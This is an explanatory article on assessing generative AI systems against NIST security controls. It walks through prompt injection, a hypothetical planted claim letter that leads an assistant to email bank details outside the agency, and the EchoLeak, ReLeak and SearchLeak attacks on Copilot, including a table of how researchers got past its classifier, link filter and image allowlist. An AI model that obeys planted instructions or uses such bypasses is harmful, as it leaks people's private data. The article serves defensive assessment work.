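# Security assessment of generative AI: how red-teaming complements standard controls

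## What a conventional security assessment checks

An information security assessment is a planned check of the safeguards on a computer system. An assessor finds out whether each safeguard is in place and works, then reports the weaknesses to the person who decides whether the system may run. Governments, banks and hospitals have long assessed databases, websites and office networks this way. They now also assess generative AI systems, which are built around a trained model that produces text, images or computer code on request. For these systems they often add red-teaming, in which people or programs act as an adversary with stated goals and means. Red-teaming is older than generative AI and was already an option in conventional assessments.

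A conventional security assessment exists to protect three properties of information. Confidentiality means only people with permission can see it. Integrity means nobody can improperly change or destroy it, and availability means the people who need it can get to it in time. In a hospital, confidentiality fails when a patient's record leaks, integrity fails when someone tampers with it, and availability fails when no doctor can open it during an operation.

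A security control is a safeguard that a system must have to protect those properties. Examples include encryption, event logging, a lock on the server room and a rule that two people must approve each payment. US federal agencies choose their controls from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's security standards. Practitioners call it SP 800-53. The 492-page catalogue groups controls into families with two-letter codes, such as AC for access control. Many controls have numbered enhancements, which extend the basic requirement, and many have blanks for the organization to fill in, such as how often it will repeat a review. In August 2025 NIST issued a minor release that added three controls and enhancements.

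### The seven steps of the Risk Management Framework

No system needs the whole catalogue. Agencies decide which controls apply, and what to do about the ones that fail, by following a procedure that NIST set out in NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). A White House budget office directive, Circular A-130, obliges federal agencies to use the framework, and other organizations may adopt it. NIST (2016) summarizes its seven steps on an overview page:

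1. Prepare. The organization assigns roles, settles how much risk it will tolerate and identifies the information the system will handle.
2. Categorize. Staff judge how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do, and rate the system's impact as low, moderate or high.
3. Select. They take the baseline for that rating, which is a starting set of controls, and tailor it to the system. An overlay, a published set of adjustments for one kind of system, can do part of the tailoring for them.
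4. Implement. Engineers and managers put the controls in place and write down how they did it, in a document called the security plan.
5. Assess. An assessor determines whether the controls are in place, operate as intended and produce the desired results.
6. Authorize. A senior official weighs the risk that remains and decides whether the system may operate.
7. Monitor. The organization keeps watching the controls and the risks for as long as the system runs.

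These steps also apply to AI systems. The US Department of Defense (2025), in its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, applies the traditional framework to them and adds that their particular security problems call for tailoring. The department requires system owners to record each departure from the baseline in the security plan, where the authorizing official can see it, and to track any resulting unmitigated risk until they close it.

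### Inside the assess step

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Security and Privacy Assessment and Authorization Handbook* (2025) divides the assess step into six tasks: select the assessor, prepare the assessment plan, assess the controls, write the report, make initial repairs, and write a plan of action for whatever is left.

The choice of assessor matters because system owners have an interest in a clean result. Under an enhancement to CA-2, the catalogue's control on assessments, organizations employ independent assessors, who may not check their own work or have a stake in how the system was built or is run. They may come from another part of the same organization or from an outside firm. The authorizing official decides how much independence a given system needs. If an organization is too small to separate the roles, NIST accepts having independent experts review the results for completeness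 and accuracy instead. NIST also expects assessors to know the system's hardware and software.

NIST publishes a companion guide to conducting assessments, Special Publication 800-53A, and patched the current edition (NIST, 2022) in November 2023. The guide lists four kinds of things an assessor can look at: specifications (policies, plans and designs), mechanisms (hardware and software safeguards), activities that people perform, such as making backups, and the people themselves. It gives assessors three methods. They can examine something by reviewing, inspecting or analysing it, for instance by reading a policy or a list of accounts. They can interview staff to clarify vague documents or learn what really happens. They can also test a mechanism or activity under set conditions and compare its behaviour with what it should do. Using more than one method is worthwhile because they can give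 different results. A policy may be excellent and its administrator sincere while the software enforces something else. Assessors also choose how rigorous to be. In a sister guide for systems outside the government that hold sensitive federal information, Ross and Pillitteri describe rigor in terms of depth, or how closely the assessor looks, and coverage, or how much of the system the assessor looks at.

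Three documents carry the results from the assessor to the official.

| Document | Who writes it, and when | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment plan | The assessor, before any checking begins; the authorizing official or a representative approves it | The controls to check, the procedures, the environment, and the team and its duties |
| Assessment report | The assessor, after the checks | The result for each control, with enough detail for a reader to judge whether the result is accurate and complete |
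| Plan of action and milestones | The system owner, after the report, with regular updates | The weaknesses that remain, the planned repairs and their dates |

In *RMH Chapter 4 Security Assessment Authorization*, a handbook chapter from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, the assessment plan sets the scope of the work and the assessment report goes to the authorizing official. That official bases the decision on a package consisting of the security and privacy plans, the assessment report, and the plan of action. NIST does not list the assessment plan as part of this package, so someone who reads only the package may have to infer from the report what the assessor did not plan to check.

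An assessment report is built from determination statements, each a single claim about the system. Assessors break each control into these statements and judge each one "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", according to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 2.4.3*. A hurried assessor can treat the statements as a checklist, but when NIST announced the draft of the current guide in 2021, it said that assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results, or generating paperwork". The useful part of the work comes after the verdict, when the assessor explains what a weakness would let someone do.

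### One control, from requirement to finding

Least privilege, control AC-6 in the catalogue, is an example of this sequence. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists it in the moderate and high baselines, so most systems of any consequence must have it. Under this control, people may have only the access they need to do their assigned work, and the same limit applies to programs that act for them. Its enhancements also require, among other things, a periodic review of who holds which privileges and a log of every use of a privileged function.

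Suppose a federal agency keeps benefit claims in a case-management system, and a small program inside it compiles statistics every night. The security plan allows this program only to read claims and write to a reports folder. The assessor examines the plan and the database's list of permissions. The list is long and partly inherited from group settings, so the assessor also interviews the database administrator, who explains the rule correctly and believes the system enforces it. The assessor then tests the rule by signing in to a copy of the system with the program's account and trying to change the amount on a claim.

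The database accepts the change because an engineer gave the account extra permissions two years earlier to move some old records, and nobody revoked the permissions afterward. One attempt is enough to establish this, because the database applies the same rule to the account every time. The assessor marks the statement "other than satisfied" and reports which account it was, what the attempt changed, and the risk that anyone who gained control of the statistics program could alter payments. NIST also warns, in another enhancement, that a program running with more privileges than the person using it can indirectly give that person the extra privileges.

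The next step depends on how hard the repair is. If the owner can remove the permission that afternoon, the assessor tests again and the report lists the weakness as found and fixed. If the statistics program is old and will not start without the permission, the owner enters the weakness in the plan of action, with a date for replacing the program. Until that date, a clerk reviews every change the account makes. This review is a compensating control, which limits the harm from a weakness that the owner cannot yet remove. The authorizing official decides whether the residual risk, the risk that remains despite the clerk's review, is acceptable in the meantime.

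### Scanning, penetration testing and red-team exercises

So far the assessor has started from a list of required safeguards. Assessors have also long worked, to varying degrees, from the point of view of an attacker, who starts from something worth stealing or changing.

A vulnerability scan is the most limited of these checks. A program compares the system's software versions and settings with a database of known flaws and lists the matches. On the claims system, it might report that the web server lacks a recent update. It would not normally show what an intruder could do with that flaw, such as using it to reach the statistics account.

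Penetration testing, control CA-8, goes further by having skilled people try to break in. In the standard method NIST describes, testers study the system with full knowledge of its design, identify likely weaknesses, and then try to exploit them to see which are real. Before they begin, all parties agree on rules of engagement, which set the scope and the permitted methods and can also govern how testers handle any protected information they find. In the claims system, a tester might use the out-of-date web server to reach the statistics account, and then use that account to change a payment. Two findings that looked minor when reported separately would then become one serious finding. According to NIST, such a test measures how well a system resists adversaries within given limits of time, resources and skill, so a two-week test without a break-in is evidence only about what those testers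 could do in two weeks.

The catalogue lists the red-team exercise as an enhancement of penetration testing, CA-8(2). The exercise covers the organization as well as its technology. The team simulates an adversary who wants to disrupt the organization's work, and the exercise also examines whether the organization can defend itself. Team members may send deceptive emails, telephone staff or look over someone's shoulder at a screen. NIST notes that penetration testing may take place mainly in a laboratory, while a red-team exercise can come closer to real conditions. A red team trying to get a false claim paid might ignore the web server, persuade the help desk to reset a caseworker's password, and wait to see whether anyone notices.

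NIST published this text in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT introduced generative AI to a mass public. Adversarial testing was already an established, though not universal, part of security assessment. NIST's separate volume of baselines includes penetration testing only for high-impact systems and doesn't include red-team exercises in any baseline, so an agency has to choose to add them. AI developers later adopted the term "red-teaming" and broadened its meaning, and people still dispute what it covers.

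Private companies more often use ISO/IEC 27001 certification and SOC 2 reports. As in the federal process, an independent examiner collects evidence and compares an organization's safeguards with published criteria. ISO/IEC 27001 certification covers an organization's system for managing security, while a SOC 2 report gives customers an accountant's opinion on a service's controls. Unlike the federal process, neither ends with an official accepting the risk of a particular system.

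### The parts of a generative AI system

Suppose the agency adds an AI assistant to its claims system to answer caseworkers' questions and draft letters to claimants. An assessor needs to separate the model from the system around it, even though people tend to call the whole thing "the AI".

The model is a trained network that takes in a sequence of text and computes a likely continuation, piece by piece, using numerical values fixed during training. Few agencies train their own. In *SAFE-AI*, a framework from the non-profit research organization MITRE, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) call models "essentially opaque" and point out that the cost of training leads most organizations to acquire a model from outside, with little or no means of determining the risks of running it. They add that a model cannot later reveal a sensitive file it has processed if it runs on the agency's own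 machines and does not change when it processes the file. If the agency later trains the model on such files, it must treat the model itself as sensitive, because someone may be able to extract their contents with well-chosen questions.

The rest of the system supplies the model with text or acts on the text it produces. When a caseworker types a question, ordinary software first places it after a system prompt, which contains the agency developers' standing instructions to answer only about claims, keep a polite tone and never reveal bank details. Yesterday's claims aren't in the model's training data, so the software also searches the agency's files and adds passages that seem relevant, called retrieved documents. Some of these, such as claimants' letters and medical forms, come from people outside the agency.

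The assistant may also have tools, which are functions it can call to look up a record, send an email or change an appointment. The model produces a request in a set format, and conventional software carries it out using an account with its own permissions. An assessor can check that account for least privilege in the same way as the statistics program's account. Developers usually call a system an agent when the model chooses a series of such steps with little human direction.

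Guardrails are meant to keep certain content out of the model or its answers. Some are separate filters, which inspect the caseworker's question before the model receives it or the draft letter before the caseworker sees it. The developer trains others into the model, such as declining to give out personal data. The assessor can find a filter in the configuration and switch it on and off, but a trained guardrail has no setting to inspect.

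An outside company often hosts the model, so each question a caseworker asks leaves the agency, along with the system prompt and the retrieved passages. The catalogue already has a control, CA-3, that covers exchanges with cloud services. It calls for an agreement that documents the interface, the security requirements, and each side's controls and responsibilities. One enhancement also covers the other systems with which the host exchanges data. The agency may also rely on others' assessments of the host if they meet its requirements, and NIST suggests considering the assessors' reputation and how much evidence they supply.

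Existing schemes for dividing up an AI system do not match this list exactly. Kressel and colleagues use four elements: the environment (networks, computing and storage), the platform (operating system and application software), the model, and the data. They define the data as what developers use to train and tune models. That definition excludes a claimant's letter that the software retrieves when a user asks a question, so an assessor who adopts the scheme has to decide where such letters belong. Leaving them out would be a mistake, because the letter reaches the model in the same stream of text as the developers' instructions, and a sentence planted in it can make the model follow an attacker's instructions (prompt injection).

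## Which assumptions of control testing fail for generative AI

In the claims system, one attempt to change a payment was enough to show that the statistics program had too much access. An assessor would have trusted the opposite result just as readily. Had the database refused the change, the assessor would have marked the control "satisfied", and the authorizing official would have relied on that refusal for every claim in the database and for months afterward. The test itself covered one claim on one afternoon. To get from there to a judgement about the whole system, an assessor has to assume several things that hold so often in conventional software that few people write them down:

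1. The system can tell instructions from data.
2. The same input produces the same output.
3. Someone has specified what correct behaviour is.
4. Engineers can patch a flaw once somebody finds it.
5. The system in use stays the same as the system the assessor tested.
6. The assessor can inspect the component that matters.

All six assumptions weaken, to different degrees, when the agency adds an AI assistant to the claims system. Most of the problems start with the loss of the boundary between instructions and data.

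### How prompt injection works

The system prompt, the caseworker's question and the retrieved passages reach the model as one stream of text. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the system prompt more weight than the text that follows. This training makes a model likely to follow the system prompt but does not guarantee it, whereas a database permission blocks a forbidden change however cleverly someone words the request.

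In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. A caseworker might write a message that is made to look like a new instruction from the developers, and the model may then answer as though the system prompt had changed. An injection meant to get past the model's content rules is usually called a jailbreak. The caseworker gains little if the assistant can open only records the caseworker could already open, but the danger grows if the assistant's account has wider permissions than the caseworker.

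An indirect prompt injection does not even require an account. In the claims system it could happen like this:

1. Someone outside the agency sends a letter about a claim. One paragraph looks like office procedure, but its author wrote it for the assistant.
2. The mailroom scans the letter and files it with the claim.
3. Two weeks later, a caseworker asks the assistant to summarize the claim, and the search software retrieves the letter.
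4. The software joins the system prompt, the question and the letter into one sequence.
5. The planted paragraph changes the model's continuation. Along with the summary, the model produces a request to look up another claimant's bank details and email them to an outside address.
6. Conventional software carries out the request, because the assistant's account has permission to read records and send email.

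Afterward, the log shows a caseworker with a valid login and an account acting within its permissions. Every access check worked.

### Input validation, for a database and for a letter

The federal catalogue already has a control against hostile input, SI-10, which applies to moderate- and high-impact systems. Cloudaware's *SI-10 Information Input Validation* shows that organizations must check the validity of their inputs but specify for themselves which inputs to check. Tarleton State University's *SI-10* lists familiar checks on character set, length, numerical range and acceptable values. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-10* gives NIST's reason for the control. Programs send each other structured messages that mix raw data with control information, and an attacker who can insert special characters into the data may get the receiving program to treat it as a command.

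Suppose a caseworker looks up a claimant by surname, and a badly written program pastes whatever the caseworker types into a command in SQL, the language that most databases use. In an attack called SQL injection, a quotation mark in the surname box can end the name early, so that the database runs the rest of the text as a command. Banning the character would also block surnames such as O'Brien, because it doubles as an apostrophe. A parameterised query prevents the attack without banning any characters. The program sends the command with a gap for the name and sends the name separately, so the database only compares the name with the surnames on file, whatever it contains.

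An assessor can verify this by reading the code to confirm that every query has that form, then typing a fragment of a command into the box. The database searches for a claimant with that name and finds no match. One trial is persuasive because the assessor already knows from the code why every other trial would end the same way.

The letter with the planted paragraph also passes the usual checks, since it contains ordinary characters and is of normal length. Nobody can list the acceptable values of a letter, because claimants must be free to describe whatever has happened to them. Developers also cannot stop the letter from affecting what the model does by passing it in separately, as they do with a surname. The model has to process the letter's meaning to summarize it, and the planted paragraph influences the model through that meaning.

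SI-10 leaves each agency to specify which inputs it checks, which makes this problem easy to miss. An agency that lists "all form fields" can legitimately pass the control even if nobody checks the retrieved letters. Adding "retrieved documents" to the list makes the agency's security plan more accurate, but the assessor still has no rule to test those documents against.

Input validation becomes useful again when applied to the model's output. A tool request has a set format, so conventional software can check that an appointment date is a date and that an email is going to the address on file. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, recommend treating all model output as untrusted until it passes such checks. The address check would have stopped the email to the outside address, but it would not stop the assistant from putting false information in a letter to the right person.

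### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument

In December 2025 a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, warned security staff against treating prompt injection as another form of SQL injection. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues from these premises:

- In a database, an instruction is something the engine does, and data is something it stores or uses in a query.
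- The cures for SQL injection and related flaws work by enforcing that difference.
- A language model has no such difference to enforce. It only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far.
- Current defences include detecting attacks, training models to put instructions first and marking which text is data. They lay the distinction over a technology that does not have it.

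David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with few privileges tricks into using its own greater privileges on their behalf. Engineers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but David C doubts that they can fix it in a language model, so system owners should make attacks less likely and limit the harm. If they cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

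David C hedges the conclusion that prompt injection is incurable because the premises do not quite prove it. A system that predicts tokens might still learn to ignore planted instructions almost every time, and some ways of marking data already make attacks harder. The argument does establish the narrower point that nobody can tell from the design of current language models that they keep instructions separate from data, as an assessor can with a parameterised query, so the evidence has to come from trying attacks.

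David C is also wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways. By then, researchers had already bypassed a more sophisticated filter in a widely used product.

### EchoLeak: an email that made Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security privately told Microsoft that an outsider could steal information from Copilot by sending an employee one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account. The attack was "zero-click", meaning that the employee did not have to click a link or open an attachment, only use Copilot as usual.

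The researchers divided a long email into sections on everyday topics, such as leave and staff induction, so that Copilot's search would retrieve it for many different questions. The retrieved email led Copilot to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and attach it to the web address of an image. When the employee's browser displayed the answer, it tried to load the image and so sent the information to the attacker's server. The researchers had to get past several safeguards to do this.

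| Safeguard | Purpose | How the researchers got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection classifier | Keep emails with hidden instructions away from the model | They worded the instructions as a request to the employee |
| Link filter | Remove links to outside sites from Copilot's answers | They used a less common link format, which the filter did not recognize |
| List of approved image sources | Stop the browser from loading images from unknown sites | They used a Microsoft Teams service on the list to fetch the outside address |
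| References to sources | Show the employee which documents Copilot had used | They included a request not to mention the email |

Most of the ordinary controls were probably in order, though this is inferred from the researchers' description of the product, not from Microsoft's assessment records. Only authenticated employees could question Copilot. According to Reddy and Gujral, who studied the incident from public sources, Copilot could read only what the employee could read, and the attack needed no attachment or malware that a mail filter could catch. A customer's assessor could have marked the corresponding controls "satisfied". Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

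The boundary between text from outside the organization and information inside it failed. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" and describes it as a breach of least privilege, because an outsider's email determined what happened to internal data. The description is fair, but the least-privilege control, AC-6, would probably not have caught the problem. AC-6 limits users and the processes that act for them. Copilot was acting for the employee with the employee's permissions, and the email had no privileges to exceed because it was neither a user nor a process.

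However, one conventional safeguard was faulty because the list of approved image sources included a service that would fetch any address on request. A penetration tester who knew nothing about language models could have found this flaw. Reddy and Gujral match this last step of the attack to the catalogue's controls on information flow (AC-4) and boundary protection (SC-7).

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Security and Microsoft made it public on June 11. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in the wild and that customers did not need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Less is public about the repair. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip the unusual links and embedded images from outside content, and reported options to keep outside messages from Copilot in some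 contexts. Such changes block ways for data to leave and limit the outside content that reaches Copilot, but they don't make the model any better at separating instructions from data.

The public record still describes the flaw in older terms. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, classifies it as command injection and gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. A year later, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) put another Copilot leak in the same category, which it defines as a failure to neutralize "special elements used in a command". SQL has such elements, including the quotation mark, but an ordinary sentence has none that a filter could remove.

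### Why patches close routes but leave the weakness

When engineers fix a faulty line of code, the attack that relied on it normally stops working on every updated copy. The repair for EchoLeak stopped that attack, but researchers then found other ways to get data out of Copilot. One of them, SearchLeak, worked against the enterprise version despite its additional guardrails, according to The Next Web.

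In December 2026 the team that had found EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click attacks. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Each began with an email that the victim never opened, and each sent data out by a different route, as *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains. In the first, Microsoft's Bing service fetched an image whose address contained the stolen data. In the second, Copilot saved the data in a link inside a document, and the data left when Microsoft's background software processed the file. The third used code that Copilot ran in an environment that was supposed to have no network access. Microsoft patched all three between September and November 2026, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

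Other companies' products have had similar problems. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers could use prompt injection to extract customer records from Salesforce's agents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a leak from Atlassian's workplace assistant that bypassed a customer's own restrictions on web searches.

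These attacks depend on a combination that the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a comment on Ravia's article of the same title, Willison says that a dozen products had already shown the pattern before EchoLeak. Removing any one of the three stops this kind of theft, but it may also defeat the purpose of the assistant, for example if a claims assistant can no longer read claimants' letters.

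In the plan of action and milestones, a system owner can therefore set a completion date for closing the Bing image route, but can't honestly set one for eliminating prompt injection. Theorists have proved, under certain assumptions, that some kinds of guardrail can never catch every attack.

### Why one test no longer stands for many

A language model gives each possible next token a probability. In most products, software then picks one partly at random, so the assistant can give different answers to the same question. Developers can reduce the randomness, but small numerical differences between runs on a host's machines may still change an answer. An assessor who tries an attack once and sees it fail therefore learns less than they would from one failed attack on a database. An attack that works one time in fifty has about a four-in-five chance of failing ten times in a row.

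The input is also hard to hold constant, because the search software helps select it. This software commonly turns each passage into a list of numbers and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. Ravia describes a test of one of OpenAI's programs that produce these numbers. When the researchers added random characters to a text and swapped some letters, its similarity to the original fell as low as 0.7, where identical texts score 1. The program gave a higher score to a pair of phrases, one about greeting cards and the other about the philosophy of science. A tester who corrects the spelling in a planted letter could therefore change whether the assistant retrieves it.

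Conventional software can be unpredictable too. SearchLeak combined prompt injection with a race condition, a long-known kind of flaw that appears only when two operations happen in a particular order. Testers look for race conditions by repeating an attempt many times, but they can also read the code, find the two operations and force them into a safe order. They can look for a model's occasional failures only by repeating attempts.

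### When nobody can say exactly what is correct

To test AC-6, the assessor compared the statistics program's behaviour with a sentence in the security plan. No equally exact standard exists for the assistant's behaviour. A rule that it must never act on instructions in a letter would block legitimate work, such as when a claimant writes to ask for a later appointment and the caseworker tells the assistant to deal with it. Whether a request is proper depends on who is making it, what it concerns and what the caseworker wanted, and no system prompt covers every case. The EchoLeak attack exploited this uncertainty with instructions that would have been unremarkable in an email to an employee.

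The agency can set precise rules for the assistant's actions, even if it can't do so for language. It can forbid the assistant to email bank details outside the agency or to change a payment without a caseworker's approval, and an assessor can test both rules conventionally. For language, the closest precedent is the spam filter. Nobody has an exact definition of spam, and organizations accept that a filter will make mistakes, but they don't normally let it read their files and write to their customers, as they might let an assistant do.

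### A changing system that nobody can fully inspect

The last step of the federal process, monitoring, exists because every system changes. An AI assistant changes in more ways than most, and some of these changes do not appear in the customer's change records. The host may replace the model without notice. New letters arrive every day, and each can become part of the model's input. Some assistants also keep notes between conversations. In August 2026 TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported an attack that planted false material in Copilot's stored memory. An attacker could therefore alter what Copilot remembers while its configuration stays the same as on the day of the assessment.

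Even a fix can make an assessment out of date. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak in May 2025 without customers having to do anything, so an assessment from April described a version of Copilot they no longer had. Other updates add risk by giving data new ways out. The routes in ReLeak relied on Copilot's ability to display images, write files and run code.

Inspection faces two obstacles. The first is secrecy, which is not new. Customers can rarely read the source code of commercial software, and Ravia's team had to find a successful layout for their email without knowing how Copilot's search worked. Reports from the supplier's own assessors can partly make up for this. The second is that the model is opaque even to the company that trained it. Its engineers can see every number in the file, but they cannot find a line that determines which instructions the model will follow. Researchers can trace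 some of the computation inside a model, but not enough to guarantee its behaviour.

As a result, two of the assessor's three methods lose much of their value when applied to the model. Examining the model does not reveal its rules, and interviewing its developers reveals only what they intended. Only testing still produces direct evidence, one attempt at a time.

### How much still carries over

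Most of an AI system is conventional software, and most of the control catalogue applies to it almost unchanged. Someone still has to patch the servers, limit the accounts, keep the logs and separate the network that holds the claims from the internet. Adding an assistant to the claims system does not reduce the damage a stolen administrator password could do there.

These controls also work against prompt injection, because they limit what a misled model can do. Reddy and Gujral judged which of eight defences would prevent a leak like EchoLeak. They expected success from lists of permitted web addresses, strict rules on what a browser may load, a controlled service for fetching images, and human review. None of these requires the model to recognize an attack. They expected labels marking outside text to be insufficient on their own. They based these judgements on reasoning, not experiments,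 and their paper is partly inconsistent. Their table rates a default of using only internal sources as insufficient, while their text says that EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot had never used outside emails to answer internal questions.

David C reaches a similar position by arguing that the model itself cannot be fixed. David C favours safeguards that do not depend on a language model, and endorses the rule that a model should have only a party's privileges while it is processing that party's text. Under that rule, the claims assistant could not open other people's records while reading a claimant's letter. David C also recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. Attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack, and failed tool requests may reveal them.

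Earlier technologies have also had flaws that nobody could fully patch. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks on computer processors. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next, and the guesses leave traces from which another program can work out secret data. Manufacturers and software companies blocked particular variants, sometimes making processors slower, but they could not give up the guessing, and researchers kept finding new variants for years. The internet's routing protocol, BGP, has an even older weakness. Networks use it to announce which addresses they can reach, but its designers included no way for them to check one another's announcements. In 2008 a Pakistani telecom company trying to block YouTube at home made it unreachable in much of the world. Authorizing officials kept using both technologies, accepting a residual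 risk and relying on compensating controls.

The comparison shows that an official can reasonably authorize a system with a flaw that cannot be fixed, but the one in generative AI may be easier to exploit than the others. A Spectre attack typically requires the attacker to run code on the victim's machine and measure time very precisely. Network operators can check a routing announcement against signed records of who holds the addresses, although not every network does so and the records do not verify the whole route. An attacker could exploit EchoLeak by sending an email, and defenders have no comparable record of legitimate sentences to check an email against.

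Conventional controls can also block only actions that the agency never wants, such as sending bank details to a stranger, and not the tasks it bought the assistant to do. If caseworkers rely on the assistant's summaries, a planted paragraph could make it leave out a medical report. Someone could then lose a benefit even though the assistant accessed nothing forbidden and no data left the network.

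## Adding AI-specific questions to existing security controls

The agency that runs the claims system already has staff who know the federal control catalogue, and its security plans and reports follow the catalogue's numbering. A separate rulebook for the AI assistant would give the agency a second process to run. MITRE and NIST have both chosen to keep the catalogue and add to it. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives two reasons: the security of an AI system is "closely intertwined" with that of the computers and networks it runs on, and many organizations already have procedures for choosing and assessing the catalogue's controls.

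An organization can extend the catalogue by selecting a control that its baseline leaves out, or by filling in a blank in a control's text, for example to require a vulnerability scan after every change of model. It can also add an explanation of what a control means for an AI system. Changing the wording of the requirement itself is the strongest step, because assessors derive their determination statements from that wording.

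An added question can make a weakness look covered when it is not. A question helps an assessor only if some possible answer would count as a failure. "Can the assistant's account change a payment?" has such an answer, but "How does the assistant detect planted instructions?" may not, because the system owner can name the filter in almost any product that has one.

### SAFE-AI's threats and controls

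MITRE published SAFE-AI (Kressel et al.) in April 2025, before NIST had issued any controls written for AI systems. SAFE-AI changes three of the seven steps in the Risk Management Framework. In the preparation step, an organization brings in AI specialists, reconsiders how much AI risk it will tolerate, includes AI threats in its wider risk assessment, and checks that the controls shared across its systems still suit AI. When selecting controls, it matches them to a list of AI threats. When assessing them, it asks the system's owner and staff additional interview questions. The reporting requirements don't change.

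Most of the threats correspond to entries in ATLAS, MITRE's public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS draws on real attacks and on demonstrations by red teams and researchers. Its layout follows ATT&CK, MITRE's older equivalent for ordinary computer systems. Each column is a tactic, or attacker's goal, such as getting into a system or taking data out, and lists techniques for achieving it. The version in SAFE-AI has 14 tactics, and prompt injection appears under four of them: initial access, persistence, privilege escalation and defense evasion. An assessor who thinks of prompt injection only as a way in could miss planted text that helps an attacker stay in the system.

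SAFE-AI's main table lists 40 threats, one per row. Each row describes the concern and lists the relevant controls under four system elements: environment, platform, model and data. It ends with a note on residual risk and the number of a related entry in a MITRE knowledge base. Some threats, such as model theft and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), are specific to AI. Others, such as unpatched software and weak backups, apply to any system, and the row describes what AI changes. For example, backups are harder because AI systems can hold far more data than other software.

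Across all the rows, Kressel and colleagues mark 100 controls and enhancements as potentially affected by AI. By their count, 78 of these already apply to a moderate-impact system, seven more apply only to high-impact systems, and 15 belong to no baseline. One of the 15 is tainting (SI-20), which means hiding a marker in data or a model so that its owner can recognize a stolen copy. If the claims system has a moderate rating, the agency has at most 22 controls to consider adding. The rest of the work is asking new questions about controls it already has.

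### Following indirect prompt injection across its row

SAFE-AI (Kressel et al.) lists six controls for indirect prompt injection, all under the platform, and leaves the cells for the environment, the model and the data empty. The middle column of the table below condenses its interview questions. The last column gives example tests for the claims assistant, since SAFE-AI supplies only questions.

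| Control | Interview question, condensed | A test in the claims system |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-6) | What keeps the chat plugin away from sensitive information? | Use the assistant's account to try to open an unrelated claim |
| Audit record review (AU-6) | What records do the plugin and the platform produce? | Request a summary, then look for each retrieved document and tool request in the log |
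| Access restrictions for change (CM-5) | Who authorizes changes to the plugin? | Try to add a tool from an account without approval |
| Malicious code protection (SI-3) | What scans for indirect prompt injection? | File a letter containing a harmless planted instruction and see whether the scanner flags it |
| System monitoring (SI-4) | How does monitoring detect indirect prompt injection? | Check whether the same letter raises an alert |
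| Input validation (SI-10) | What checks prevent indirect prompt injection? | Reword the letter several times and see which versions reach the model |

Tests of the account, the log and the approval process work much as they did before the agency added the assistant. If the database blocks access to the unrelated claim, the assessor can confirm the reason in the list of permissions. Tests of scanning, monitoring and validation are less conclusive. They can prove that a safeguard has a gap, as when the scanner misses a letter, but flagging one letter doesn't prove that the scanner will recognize others.

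The note on residual risk covers this limit. The controls can be only partly effective because planted text can come from any source the organization does not control. Kressel and colleagues add that prompts that "do not appear to be malicious" may exploit unknown flaws in how an AI component responds. The EchoLeak email was such a prompt. This note is arguably the most useful cell in the row, because it shows the authorizing official that the system would still be exposed after six "satisfied" verdicts.

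The row omits controls that apply to the end of such an attack. For example, information flow (AC-4) and boundary protection (SC-7) were relevant to the last step of EchoLeak, but SAFE-AI lists AC-4 under the disclosure of sensitive information and SC-7 only under data poisoning. Another row, on "excessive agency", covers assistants with more tools, permissions or freedom to act than their work requires, and it recommends human approval for all actions. An assessor therefore has to trace an attack from the planted message to the stolen data and collect controls from every row that applies to a step.

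Retrieved documents, which fall outside SAFE-AI's definition of data, are hard to categorize. SAFE-AI's interview questions cover indirect prompt injection under both "data" and "platform", but its threat table leaves the data cell empty. Treating retrieved documents as part of the platform at least puts them in the column that has all six controls.

### Interview questions that are too easy to answer

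One question for SI-10 is "What information input validation does the AI platform contain to prevent indirect prompt injection?" The expected answer is the question reworded as a statement, with a blank where the system owner names the checks. Almost any filter can fill the blank. Another expected answer is that staff regularly update and review the prompt filters, with a blank for the method. Kressel and colleagues set no standard in either case for telling a good answer from a poor one.

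The blanks, which NIST's catalogue also has, let an organization fill in details about its own systems, which it knows better than a central author does. SAFE-AI's questions are also meant for planning, so an assessor can follow a vague reply with a test. The weakness becomes serious when a hurried assessor records the reply as evidence that the control works.

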